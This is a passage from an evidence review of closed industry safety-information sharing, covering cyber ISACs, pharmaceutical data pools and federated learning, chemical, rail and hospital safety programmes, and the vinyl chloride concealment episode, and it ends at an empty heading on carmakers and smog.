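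AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. The law behind it, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire at the end of September 2025. The inspector general found that CISA had no final plan for what would happen after that. CISA replied that it did not intend to close AIS in the near term and would evaluate the costs and benefits by June 2026.

### Money and AI in 2026

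The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. For years federal money helped the ISAC offer free services, but the government withdrew its support during 2025. The ISAC began charging for membership on 23 June 2025, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026). Small towns and school districts may be the least able to pay, and they also tend to have the fewest security staff. If they leave, the remaining members will hear less about attacks on towns and schools like these.

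ISAC leaders see AI as a way to handle more information faster, but worry that it may reduce quality. At the 2026 conference, Anderson said that the health sector's ISAC was looking into using AI to send alerts faster and collect public information for its daily reports. Pam Lindemoen, of the retail and hospitality ISAC, feared that automation would add "noise" and cause members to stop trusting the center. She also worried that AI analysis could break the "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who had changed it. "I'm just not seeing anything on the market right now that people trust," she said. The National Council of ISACs was considering a working group on how to use AI responsibly. This is separate from the AI-ISAC that the US government has proposed.

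Vasan and colleagues tested three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, on some of these tasks. They ran 49 malware samples and replayed five real attacks on a controlled network to produce evidence that human analysts could label with the right answers. The models were better than fixed rules at separating malicious indicators from harmless activity, but found only a fraction of the malicious indicators the analysts had labelled. They also had difficulty supporting every claim with the evidence.

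To test redaction, the researchers inserted a victim's identity into reports of the attacks. When told to put privacy first, the models found nearly every identifying detail. But they sometimes confused the victim's systems with the attacker's, and they did not judge which details recipients would need. If a model removes the attacker's server address to be safe, other members can't block it. Newer models may do better, but in these tests every step needed an expert's review.

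### Why indicators are easier to share than failures

In the earlier example, the bank's warning included a domain name that belonged to the attackers, but not the reason the attachment got through. Perhaps somebody had turned off an email filter three weeks earlier, and an analyst had dismissed the first alarm. Other banks might learn more from knowing this, since they could have the same weakness long after the attackers have abandoned the domain.

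The account would also carry the legal and competitive risks described earlier and could help another attacker if the bank had not fixed the problem. A domain name reveals little about the victim and gives a competitor almost no commercial advantage. Sharing an indicator can therefore have so few drawbacks that even a small benefit makes it worthwhile.

Indicators also take less work to share and to use. Software can extract, check and block a domain, but a person has to write an account of a failure, and someone at each of the other banks has to read it and decide whether it applies. A bank analyst told Bouwman and colleagues that a counterpart elsewhere would send only some indicators or a short write-up "because their time is limited".

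FS-ISAC invites members to share lessons from incidents and vulnerabilities that are not yet public. But file fingerprints and web addresses made up more than 90% of the public data that Jin and colleagues examined, and only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. Members of a closed body may share more, but they have the same reasons to send the domain and leave out what happened with the filter.

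## What do drug companies share with one another, and what do they keep back?

On 13 March 2006 Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men in London, the first people to receive it. Two other volunteers received a placebo. Parexel dosed all six men within about an hour, which left little time to learn from the first man's reaction. By midnight all six needed intensive care, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, proteins that can cause severe inflammation. Some of the men were permanently injured, according to *Living in LALA land*.

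TeGenero, the drug's developer, had tested it on monkeys at doses up to 500 times higher without seeing such a reaction. Scientists later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule that TGN1412 targets. Results from people given related drugs might have been a better guide. Bioethics Today's *The Disasterous Clinical Trial in London* relayed a press report that an American antibody acting on the same pathway had caused severe side effects in about half of a group of dying cancer patients. Those results were not secret, since researchers had presented them at a conference in May 2005.

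It is less clear whether anyone withheld relevant findings. FDAnews' *Key Data 'Missing' in Drug Trial* (2006) reported that Dutch experts had concluded that UK regulators did not receive findings that might have warned them. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, had found no evidence of undisclosed studies, but it had also approved the trial.

The UK government appointed an Expert Scientific Group to recommend changes. In its interim report, the group pointed out that researchers had no access to information about trials that others had halted for safety reasons, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. In December 2006 the group recommended that developers, research funders and regulators speed up the collection of unpublished pre-clinical results relevant to human safety, and wrote that "the ultimate goal should be an open access database".

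In January 2016 a drug trial in France injured at least five men, one of whom died. The British Pharmacological Society's *Improve early access to data from catastrophic clinical trials* quoted the group's recommendation and called for the immediate release of the French trial's design and safety data. EU rules still treated data from early human trials as commercially sensitive, so the manufacturer could keep the data private.

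### The confidential pool that closed

The Association for Independent Clinical Research Contractors was a trade association of European units that ran early trials. Each year its members told one another, in confidence, about serious adverse events, such as deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities, whether or not the drug had caused them. Its records for 1991 to 1998 show 128 people with such an event among 65,205 entries into trials, or about one in 500. The association lost members and disbanded in 2003. The Royal Statistical Society found that the organisation that took over its work did not share this information.

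A pool like this can help because one early trial provides little information about rare harms. If n people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. TeGenero planned to give TGN1412 to 24 people in all. Even if none of them had fallen ill, the risk could have been as high as about one in eight.

The association's figures probably would not have helped anyone foresee the danger of TGN1412, because they combined many different drugs. The Royal Statistical Society criticised the available data for leaving out doses, trial designs and types of drug. It also described a new industry survey that did not require companies to say how each drug worked, in order to protect their anonymity. A developer planning a trial of a similar drug would need that information.

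### eTOX: old reports and hidden structures

Later consortia have mostly pooled results from animal studies. eTOX, a European project, began in 2010 with €18.7 million over seven years from a partnership between the EU and the drug industry. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) describe how it worked in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*. Their affiliations include two participating drug companies and Lhasa Limited, the charity that held the data.

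Drug companies rarely publish animal studies of compounds that fail. A company may still be working on related compounds and not want rivals to see the chemistry, and journals have little interest in routine toxicology.

Suppose a company gave a compound to rats for four weeks and found liver damage. To contribute the study, it had to find the report, usually on paper or in a scanned file, and get legal clearance. Someone then copied the findings by hand for each dose and sex, including measurements that had not changed. Companies had used different words for the same organs and injuries, so a team translated the findings into standard terms.

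Each company decided how sensitive its own data was. eTOX had four classes.

| Class | Who could use the data |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential shared | Everyone in the project |
| Confidential shared | The owner and Lhasa; people building models for the project could use it if they signed a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | The owner only, who could use it to check eTOX's models |

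A company could also share a study but keep the compound confidential, so that other members saw what happened to the rats but not the drug's chemical structure. By April 2014, 13 companies had contributed data from 3,970 reports. The shared database covered 1,214 drugs and drug candidates, and 477 of them (39%) had hidden structures. One of eTOX's main aims was to predict harm from a compound's structure, but software cannot learn which chemical features are dangerous from records that omit the structure.

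The database also held more information on short-term effects than long-term ones. Most of the data came from rats, and companies had concentrated on studies of up to four weeks. Even so, several companies were already using the database to compare new drug candidates with compounds that others had tested.

eTRANSAFE, eTOX's successor, shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025). Its members also explored sharing the raw toxicity data that companies use to train their own models. *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment* (2019) counts both projects as evidence that companies can share data they once considered commercially sensitive, though on a paid basis.

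### BioCelerate: an exchange run by the industry

BioCelerate's exchange has a similar purpose but is open only to companies that join BioCelerate or its parent, TransCelerate. Ten drug companies formed TransCelerate, a non-profit, in 2012 to make drug development faster and cheaper. BioCelerate started with six members, including Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline, and one project, which covered only toxicology data. BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* reports that members fund BioCelerate and that it had not disclosed its fees.

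The two organisations announced their data platform, DataCelerate, in August 2018. The project's leader, Mike Graziano of Bristol-Myers Squibb, said companies could "learn from each other" and make drug development more efficient (Ross, 2018, *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development*).

DataCelerate removes identifying details but labels each study with the drug's pharmacological class, which broadly describes how the drug works. Researchers can therefore search for studies of drugs like their own without knowing who made them. *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing*, a success story from TransCelerate itself, reports that Shionogi researchers used the label to find two studies while investigating damage to the adrenal glands. Anonymity probably protects companies less well where only one or two of them work on a class of drug.

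The exchange may have struggled to get enough data. In June 2021 TransCelerate reported that BioCelerate was trying to increase the volume of data and members' use of the platform. Outsiders can see a small sample of its data. *Data for: Cross study analyses of SEND data* contains four studies that members donated, each lasting a month and done on rats or dogs. The drugs appear only as "Compound A" and "Compound B".

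### MELLODDY: a joint model without joint data

Companies are most protective of the chemical structures and test results behind their current research. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (2023) says that confidentiality and intellectual property make it infeasible to merge private data sets for research. Companies did merge some older data in eTOX, but they were not willing to reveal all the structures.

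In the MELLODDY project, ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a model together and kept their data to themselves. The model predicts a compound's properties and biological effects from its structure. The companies used a method called federated learning:

1. Each company converts its structures into the same standard format and starts with the same model.
2. It trains its copy on its own data, which stays on its own server. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.
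3. It sends out an encrypted or otherwise protected update to those parameters.
4. The system combines the companies' updates into a better shared model, and the next round begins.

Secrecy also makes models harder to test. A fair test uses compounds unlike those in the training data, since a model can do well on near-copies without having learned much. But *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that companies also treat the similarity between their compounds and a partner's as sensitive. This means nobody could simply compare all the structures to keep near-copies out of the test.

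The companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds, and the gains were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that the companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a measure of how well a model picks out active compounds, where 1 is perfect. Joint training closed about 4% of the gap to a perfect score, which would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. It closed about 2% of the gap on a measure of how well models predict numerical values. A measure of how many compounds the models could make confident predictions about rose more, by a median of 12%.

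All ten companies benefited, so the method can get some value from data that no company would hand over. But it is a poor way to pass on a safety lesson. A company might learn that its new compound will probably be toxic, but not that a rival abandoned a similar one, or why.

Drug companies are now trying other versions of the method. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. This resembles a give-to-get rule, except that one drug company runs the exchange and uses it to improve its own tools. A separate project, FAITE, is running a pilot with five companies to see whether federated learning works for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Companies test these drugs in many different ways, which makes their results harder to combine.

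### What companies share, and what they keep

Results from control animals are among the easiest to share. These animals received no drug, so the results reveal little about a company's products. The results are also useful to every company, because a researcher who finds organ damage in a treated rat needs to know how often untreated rats have it too. BioCelerate made control data part of its first project, and TransCelerate lists a paper, written with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on what pathologists find in control animals. Companies also cooperate readily on methods, such as standard terms and file formats.

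Old and abandoned compounds make up much of eTOX, but *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, published in October 2026, reports that companies are often unwilling to share even compounds that have failed. Companies guard the chemistry of current projects most closely.

Companies also have a strong reason to hide findings that could reduce sales. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over claims that it had suppressed trial results linking its antidepressant paroxetine to suicidal thoughts in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) also cites criticism of Merck and Pfizer for withholding evidence that a class of painkillers increased the risk of heart disease. These findings came from trials in people, so pools of animal studies would not have revealed them. A closed pool could help keep such a finding from the public, as a secrecy agreement among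 chemical companies did with findings on vinyl chloride.

### Do legal duties and public registries do more?

Legal duties apply even to companies that would never join a pool. Since May 2004 the EU has required companies to report any suspected serious reaction that is unexpected, within seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening and within 15 days otherwise. In the first human trial of a drug, every serious reaction counts as unexpected. Before May 2004, UK companies did not have to report serious adverse events from the earliest trials.

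But these reports go to regulators, ethics committees and the researchers involved, so another developer may never see them. The FDA's files on antidepressants show how much can stay hidden after a company has told a regulator. The files covered 74 trials of drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, 38 with positive results and 36 with negative ones. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. Of the negative trials, three were published as negative, 11 were published as if the drug had worked, and 22 were not published.

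Public registries can correct some of this. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 99 trials, all of which had reported serious adverse events in the US registry. Of the 45 that also had a journal article, only 21 had a complete account of adverse events in the article. The study took its trials from the registry, so it could not show how many trials were missing from the registry.

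Most trials are registered and have available results, but compliance is incomplete. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a 2025 review of 347 trials that ethics committees approved in 2016, found that 5.8% were unregistered and 20.5% had no available results. Companies did better than other sponsors, often because they posted results in registries. *The TrialsTracker* (2016) found no results for 27.2% of completed industry trials. The two studies used different methods, so their figures do not show a trend.

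Registering a trial does not guarantee a balanced account of it either. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that published trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the drug whether or not the researchers had registered them in advance.

Registries also provide the weakest coverage of the trials most like TGN1412's. Researchers do not have to register phase 1 trials, which include the first tests in people, on ClinicalTrials.gov. *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, published in September 2026, notes that only about 5% of phase 1 cancer trials lead to a successful drug. Most of these trials therefore involve compounds that their developers later drop and have little commercial reason to write about.

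Legal reporting has the clearer advantage for harm to people, because companies cannot opt out of it when it becomes inconvenient. The Royal Statistical Society reached a similar view in 2007. It wanted the MHRA to combine the reports it already received with details of each trial's design, open the database to outsiders and publish regular analyses. Regulators also hold detailed toxicity data from companies' applications, but they do not publish most of it.

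Closed pools have more to add on animal studies. If a company abandons a compound before testing it on people, it may never send the animal results to a regulator. A pool such as eTOX may then be the only way for another company to find out what went wrong.

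## Does joining a closed body make members safer?

The better evidence on whether joining makes members safer comes from chemical companies, railways and children's hospitals, because some joined a safety programme while others stayed out or joined later. The safety records of US airlines and nuclear plants cannot settle the question, because almost every operator takes part in sharing.

### Why a safer industry proves little

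A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in members' accident rate with the change in non-members' over the same years. In an invented example, members' accidents fall from ten to six a year per 100 plants after a body begins, while non-members' fall from eight to five, perhaps because of a new regulation. Members' accidents fell by four and non-members' by three, so the body's estimated effect is one fewer accident a year per 100 plants. This assumes that without the body, members would have improved as much as non-members did.

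That assumption can fail because companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a body can look better than it is if companies join when they were going to improve anyway, or worse if they join because they are struggling and want help. Joining after an unusually bad year would also make the body look better than it is, just as a bad starting year may have made the airlines' figures look better.

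Lessons can also reach non-members. If non-members avoided two of their three accidents by copying members' practices, the regulation prevented only one. The body would then have prevented three of the four accidents that members avoided, and the estimate of one would be much too low.

### Responsible Care and pollution

Researchers have studied the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, more closely than most industry programmes. The US trade association now called the American Chemistry Council launched it in the late 1980s and made participation a condition of membership. Companies adopted codes of conduct, attended workshops on good practice and met to discuss problems. Studies of Responsible Care therefore measure the effect of the whole programme, and information sharing was only one part of it.

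The programme put little pressure on members at first. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and part of the industry.

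Companies that were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on little data, because it could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. It gave no sign that members improved faster.

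The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

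Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and relied on instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not affect the outcome in any other way. For example, pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join Responsible Care, which would also make the owner's Louisiana plant a member even though that plant had faced no pressure.

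They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so this was like losing almost four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, found no average change in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7% to 9% in only a few of its tests. The New Jersey example also depends on the company not passing cheaper ways of controlling pollution from one plant to another, which is doubtful for companies in a programme meant to spread good practice. The study's statistical checks address this concern but cannot rule it out.

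### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

This time their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced companies to cut these pollutants anyway, so companies that emitted a lot of them gave up less by joining a programme that also asked for cuts. Equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the economists argued that the instrument should not affect accidents directly.

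The estimate depends heavily on the method. The raw rates in the table come from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Comparison | Difference at member plants, per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Raw accident rates (1.59 for members, 1.12 for others) | 0.47 more accidents |
| Members matched with similar non-member plants | 0.66 fewer |
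| Instrument, all accidents | 2.99 fewer (69%) |
| Instrument, only accidents involving chemical processes or breaches related to the codes | 5.75 fewer (86%) |

The last two rows cannot both be right unless membership caused other kinds of accidents. The last row covers only a subset of all accidents, yet its estimate of accidents prevented is higher. The instrument method also implies that members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate among non-members. Members may have run more dangerous plants, but that is a large gap. The estimates are also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The matched comparison gives a more believable effect size, though it adjusts only for differences the researchers measured.

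If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, this was because the two goals had different costs and benefits. A company that prevents an explosion saves on damage, liability and insurance, and it may need little more than closer attention from its managers. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the data, so a company might get little in return and have less use for information about how to do it.

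Any safety advantage may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. It suggests that the programme worked mainly in its early years or that the rest of the industry caught up, partly by learning from members.

### Did independent certification help?

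Critics doubted that members followed the codes. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, it found that only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

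From 2005 the association required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management practices, and to renew the certificate every three years. Because the requirement applied only to members, researchers could compare how members and non-members changed after that date.

Two studies of third-party certification found no clear benefit. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An early draft of the emissions study was more encouraging, and Li and colleagues cited it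 in 2014 as evidence that certification had reduced pollution.

Serious accidents are rare, so certification could have had a modest effect that the first study missed. Emissions are easier to measure, so the second study is less likely to have missed an effect. A plausible reason for its result is that auditors certified how a company managed its plants, and a company could have good procedures for setting targets but still set easy ones.

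### A better reputation without better performance

Responsible Care did help the industry in another way. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined, in a sample of 735 companies, how 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000 affected other chemical companies' share prices over the following five days.

Before the Bhopal disaster in 1984, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. This improvement came mainly because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so non-members could free-ride on the programme's reputation.

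Barnett and King think communication explains the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association advertised heavily and helped companies respond to accidents. The study did not measure this outreach directly. Investors might also have become calmer as time passed after Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern when it was added to the analysis.

Responsible Care therefore seems to have made companies less dependent on one another's safety records without reducing pollution. This is good for shareholders, but it weakens one of the main reasons for companies to help a careless rival. A safety body that is good at public relations could weaken its members' motive to share information.

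Membership also had a benefit unrelated to safety. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors may have taken membership as a sign of good performance, which the evidence only partly supports.

### Close calls on the railways

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) collects reports from US railway workers about mistakes and unsafe conditions that could have led to an accident. NASA receives the reports and protects the workers' identities, as it does for pilots. A team from the railway's management, its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then looks for causes and recommends changes. The FRA's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) describes two further steps, tracking the results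 of those changes and telling employees about them.

The FRA tested the system at parts of four railways: Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the programme for 12 years, using company records, interviews, and surveys of workers at the beginning and end. Derailments fell at three of the sites and injuries at one. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. At another, derailments fell by 30% and injuries to train crews and similar staff by 18% during periods when workers used the system heavily.

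The results are encouraging, but four sites are too few to rule out chance or other local changes. The sites also needed cooperative managers and unions, and places that have them might have improved anyway. Discipline hearings fell at two sites, but that is weak evidence of safer work because the programme protects workers who report their mistakes from discipline. The link between heavy use and fewer derailments is more informative, though a period when managers took safety seriously could have led to both more reports and fewer derailments.

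A later evaluation looked at what railways did with the reports. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, classified the corrective actions:

- 43.5% were administrative or organisational.
- 27.2% were symbolic, a term that safety researchers generally use for signs, signals and warnings.
- 15.5% were engineering changes.
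- 13.8% concerned behaviour.

Engineering changes can work even when a tired worker forgets a rule, so their small share is a concern. Multer and colleagues also found that reports often lacked detail and took a long time to process, and that some managers did not take responsibility for the programme. Keeping reporters' identities confidential was harder at small railways. Metro-North, a commuter railway in the New York area, did better after it assigned one person to manage the programme and built a tool to analyse its reports.

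### The dispute over discipline

Few railways have joined. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that 23 of nearly 800 US railways were taking part in August 2022. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and the following month the largest freight railways said they would all take part.

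Talks then stalled over discipline. The companies wanted exceptions because they worried that workers could escape punishment for repeated or serious violations by reporting them. The unions replied that workers would stop reporting if managers could punish them for what they disclosed. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern agreed to a one-year pilot for about 1,000 workers in three cities, and BNSF later agreed to one for its dispatchers.

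Unlimited protection could shelter someone who ignores signals every week, but a vague exception could deter everyone else from reporting. Multer and colleagues recommend that the FRA consider as a model the airlines' ASAP programme, which does not protect deliberate violations.

The pilots have not yet shown whether the system makes large freight railways safer. The FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined how one railway introduced the system, in order to strengthen the pilot while it was running. Measuring the pilot's effect on accidents would need a different kind of study.

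### Children's hospitals

Solutions for Patient Safety is a network of children's hospitals that share data on the harm they cause patients and on ways to prevent it. Its hospitals adopt "bundles", sets of preventive steps that staff carry out in full every time. A bundle against bloodstream infections, for instance, covers how staff insert and look after tubes in large veins. Hospitals report their results to the network each month, see how they compare with others and learn from those doing better.

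*Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety Collaborative Impact on Hospital-Acquired Harm* (Lyren and colleagues, 2017) reported impressive early results. It followed 33 hospitals for three years and compared that period with the previous 12 months. Eight of nine common types of harm became 9% to 71% less frequent. Among the 21 hospitals that also worked on their safety culture, the 12-month average rate of serious safety events fell by half.

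The hospitals had volunteered, however, and the study had no comparison group. Hospitals across the country were trying to reduce the same kinds of harm, with encouragement from the federal government. If infections were already falling before a hospital joined, its average would be lower after joining than before, even if the network had no effect.

Coffey and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Association Between Hospital-Acquired Harm Outcomes and Membership in a National Patient Safety Collaborative* by studying 99 hospitals that joined the collaborative at different times between 2012 and 2016. For each type of harm, they estimated the trend in the year before joining, then checked whether the rate dropped when hospitals joined or fell faster over the next three years. The different joining dates helped them separate the effect of the collaborative from national changes that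 affected all the hospitals at once.

After this adjustment, only three of eight types of harm showed an improvement. Bloodstream infections and serious falls dropped when hospitals joined, and harm from medicines declined faster afterwards. For the other five types, the study could not distinguish the network's effect from the existing trend.

The hospitals that joined in 2012 and 2013 improved more than those that joined later. The early hospitals may have been keener, or the later ones may already have copied some of the network's methods, in which case the study understates the network's benefits. One year is also a short time to establish a trend, every hospital eventually joined, and several of the researchers had helped lead the network. Even so, the study's design makes it better evidence than the railway evaluations that a sharing network made its members safer.

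### Sanctions, protection and practical help

Andrew King, who worked on two of the Responsible Care studies, argues that effective self-regulation needs outside pressure and an impartial check on members, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The pollution results support his point about pressure, since members faced no penalty and did no better than non-members. The certification results suggest that a check alone achieves little, at least if it covers procedures and lets companies choose their own targets.

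But sanctions may not always be necessary. The accident study suggests that chemical companies may have acted without them when safety also saved money, and hospitals in the network improved on some measures even though the network lacked INPO's powers over its members. Sanctions probably matter most when a fix costs a company more than the company gains from it. None of these studies compared similar bodies with and without sanctions, so this is an inference from quite different industries.

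The evidence on protecting reporters is narrower. Railway workers have reported close calls that managers might never have heard about, and the dispute since 2023 shows that both sides think the terms matter a great deal. But no study has compared railways that offered strong protection with those that offered less. Even with protection, a railway may still fail to replace a faulty switch after a worker reports it.

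The evidence is strongest for practical help, and most of it comes from the hospitals. The network gave them specific steps to follow, a common way to measure results and other hospitals to learn from. They got all of these at once, so Coffey and colleagues could not tell which made the difference, or whether exchanging data alone would have helped. Metro-North's experience also supports practical help, since having someone responsible for the programme helped it use the reports it received.

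## When has closed sharing hidden hazards or held back competition?

A closed body can help its members and still harm workers, customers or rivals. Members have done such harm mainly by hiding a hazard from the people exposed to it, agreeing not to compete on safety, or writing rules that suited them but did too little to reduce the danger.

### A hidden hazard: vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into PVC plastic. In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), the US chemical industry's trade association, set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for the gas in workplace air. In 1961 Dow Chemical published animal tests that found signs of liver damage at 200 ppm, which suggested the limit was too high.

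In the mid-1960s, companies in Europe and the United States told one another about a painful disease that destroyed bone in workers' fingers, but did not tell the public or regulators. According to *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, University of Michigan researchers who studied the disease for the Manufacturing Chemists' Association (MCA) recommended in 1969 enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride gas below 50 ppm. The MCA's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written, and the version published in 1971 described the cause of the disease as unknown.

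In July 1971 Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, began a large series of animal experiments with vinyl chloride, partly funded by European manufacturers. US companies wanted to know what he found, and in October 1972 they pledged to hold the information "strictly in confidence" unless the European sponsors agreed to its release, according to PBS's *The Documents*, a set of excerpts from industry papers.

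The two groups met in Washington on 14 November 1972. A representative of the British company ICI refused to discuss the European work until everyone had put away their note paper. The Americans then learned that Maltoni had found cancer in animals that breathed 250 ppm, half the permitted level. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1973 | NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace health research, asks for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride |
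| 5 February | An Ethyl Corporation memo records agreement that the results "certainly indicate a positive carcinogenic effect" |
| 26 March | An industry letter mentions a "moral obligation not to withhold" significant information from the government |
| April | Maltoni presents early results at a conference in Bologna, apparently without attracting regulators' attention |
| 21 May | An MCA document advises against volunteering the European project, but says the industry could not deny knowing about it if asked |
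| 31 May | A Union Carbide memo warns that the March letter could look like evidence of an illegal conspiracy if the information stayed secret |
| 17 July | Industry representatives meet NIOSH |
| 22 January 1974 | The manufacturer B.F. Goodrich tells the government about workers' deaths from a rare liver cancer |

Soffritti and colleagues report that at the July meeting the companies did not mention Maltoni's findings at 250 ppm, though they did mention an older study that had found cancer in rats at 30,000 ppm. Two days later, a Union Carbide memo said that the chances of "precipitous action by NIOSH" had materially lessened. In a confidential letter headed *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, the MCA's George Best told the sponsoring companies that the presentation was "well received" (Best, 1973).

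Meanwhile the companies used the findings to protect themselves. Some hair sprays and other aerosols contained vinyl chloride. According to a Union Carbide memo, a supplier's liability to the public was essentially unlimited, whereas compensation laws limited what it owed its workers. Dow stopped selling the gas for aerosols. But the MCA's minutes from January 1973 show members worrying that discouraging this use too insistently might draw "undue and premature attention" to the danger in factories.

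V. K. Rowe of Dow, who attended the July meeting, later disputed the claim of concealment. In May 1974, after consulting his notes, he said the companies had told NIOSH about the tumours at 250 ppm. NIOSH's notes and its staff's recollections did not confirm this. The companies also had a contractual reason to stay silent, because the results were preliminary and belonged to the European sponsors.

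Historians also disagree about the episode. Soffritti and colleagues rely heavily on *Deceit and Denial*, in which Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner argue that the industry deliberately hid the danger. Philip Scranton, a historian whom chemical companies hired during later litigation, criticised the book's scholarship. The excerpts on PBS's site are short and accompanied a television programme, so they may leave out passages that would help the companies' case. Nor can we tell from them what somebody said aloud in July 1973. But the advice not to volunteer information about the European project is hard to reconcile with a plan to tell NIOSH everything.

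The harm done by the delay is less certain. After Goodrich reported the deaths, the government moved fast, cutting the limit to 50 ppm on 5 April 1974 and later to 1 ppm. If the companies had spoken up in November 1972, workers might have had this protection up to 14 months earlier. But the older rat study had been public since 1970 without leading to a strict limit, so regulators might still have waited until people died.

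The closed exchange may even have helped reveal the danger. Soffritti and colleagues think Maltoni's findings influenced Goodrich's decision to report the deaths. The industry still fought the 1 ppm limit in court and lost in January 1975. It had predicted that compliance could cost as much as $90 billion, but a later analysis put the cost at $278 million.

### An agreement not to compete: US carmakers and smog

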